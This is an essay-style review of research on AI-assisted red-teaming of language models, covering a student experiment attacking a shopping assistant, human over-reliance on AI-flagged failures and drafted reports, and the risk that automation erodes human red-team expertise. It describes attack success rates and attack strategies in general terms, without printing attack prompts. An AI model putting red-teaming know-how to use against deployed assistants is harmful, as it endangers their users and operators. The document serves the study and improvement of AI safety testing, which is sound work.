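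*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of dividing the work between a person and an AI model. The model suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while the person chose what to send, read the replies and made the final decisions. The participants were 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping assistant with the model's help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order.

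| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate per person | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Total attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Attempts rose by only a quarter, which can't account for most of the improvement. The suggestions gave novices attack knowledge they didn't have. Even so, they weren't enough for 35 of the 71, who never succeeded in either condition.

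The results on judging are less reassuring. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 as successful attacks. When the AI flagged a failure, the student recorded the same type 96% of the time. Students had the final say, but they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

Experienced red-teamers who had more than 12 minutes might be more critical. Still, the experiment suggests that giving a person the last decision isn't enough to keep human judgement in the process. As a simple safeguard, people could record their own verdicts before seeing the machine's. The developer could then count disagreements and ask a subject expert to settle them.

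### Keeping human red-teamers in practice

Automation may also take away the work through which people become experts. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use automation to make people more proficient, not only to test more cheaply. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, in which workers decide what social media companies should remove. Moderators often developed specialised knowledge, for example of terrorist material. Companies turned to automation to cut costs and process more posts, which pressured moderators to work faster without more support. Many left, and the companies lost their expertise.

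The comparison with moderators is a reason to worry that red-teamers will leave, but it can't be used to estimate how long they will stay. Poor pay and distressing work also drove moderators away, and a well-paid red-teamer with better tools might stay longer. Even with good working conditions, though, machines will probably take over the easy attacks first, which would leave beginners without the attacks they learn from.

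Suppose a beginner succeeds on 10% of easy attempts and 0.5% of hard ones, and makes 100 attempts a month, half of each kind. The beginner has about five successes a month to learn from. If a program takes over the easy attempts and the beginner makes 100 hard ones instead, the beginner will have about one success every two months. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study improved only after their first success, so automating the easy attempts could slow learning considerably.

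Park and colleagues found signs that AI assistance can teach red-teamers as well as replace them. The attacks students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had access to the AI's suggestions, compared with 4.4% in the session without help. Some students said the suggestions had taught them to think more systematically. Others noticed they were copying the AI's style, and one "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But the students who chose to write their own attacks may have been more able, and a 12-minute session can't show what happens over a year.

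How much human proficiency a developer would lose by automating red-teaming depends on what makes red-teamers succeed. Biologists learn to recognise dangerous biology by working in laboratories, so they would keep that expertise if jailbreaking were automated. A library can preserve much attack knowledge, provided someone keeps adding to it. General skill is the most vulnerable, because practice may be the only way to acquire it. If success depends mostly on the number of attempts, there is little human proficiency to lose.

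A person who can still attack models without help offers an independent check on automated attackers, and developers seem to have no other way to notice what those attackers miss. This weakens the argument that human proficiency won't matter once machines attack better than anyone, just as few accountants now need to add long columns by hand. Park and colleagues warn that automated attackers may have the same blind spots as the models they test. The Beam report also notes that Shade's prompt injection attacker was trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons with other models uncertain.

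Developers could protect that ability with modest effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest automated training materials that introduce harmful content gradually, and tools that produce variations on an expert's own prompts. A team could also set aside time for manual attacks, or have people try a new target before they see the machine's results. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether people still find anything the machine misses.

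A longer experiment could test whether automating the easy attacks harms the training of new experts. One group of beginners would use automated attackers from their first day, while another would work by hand for three months before getting the same tools. After six months, both groups would attack an unfamiliar target without help. If the first group did just as well, developers could automate the easy attacks without harming beginners' training.
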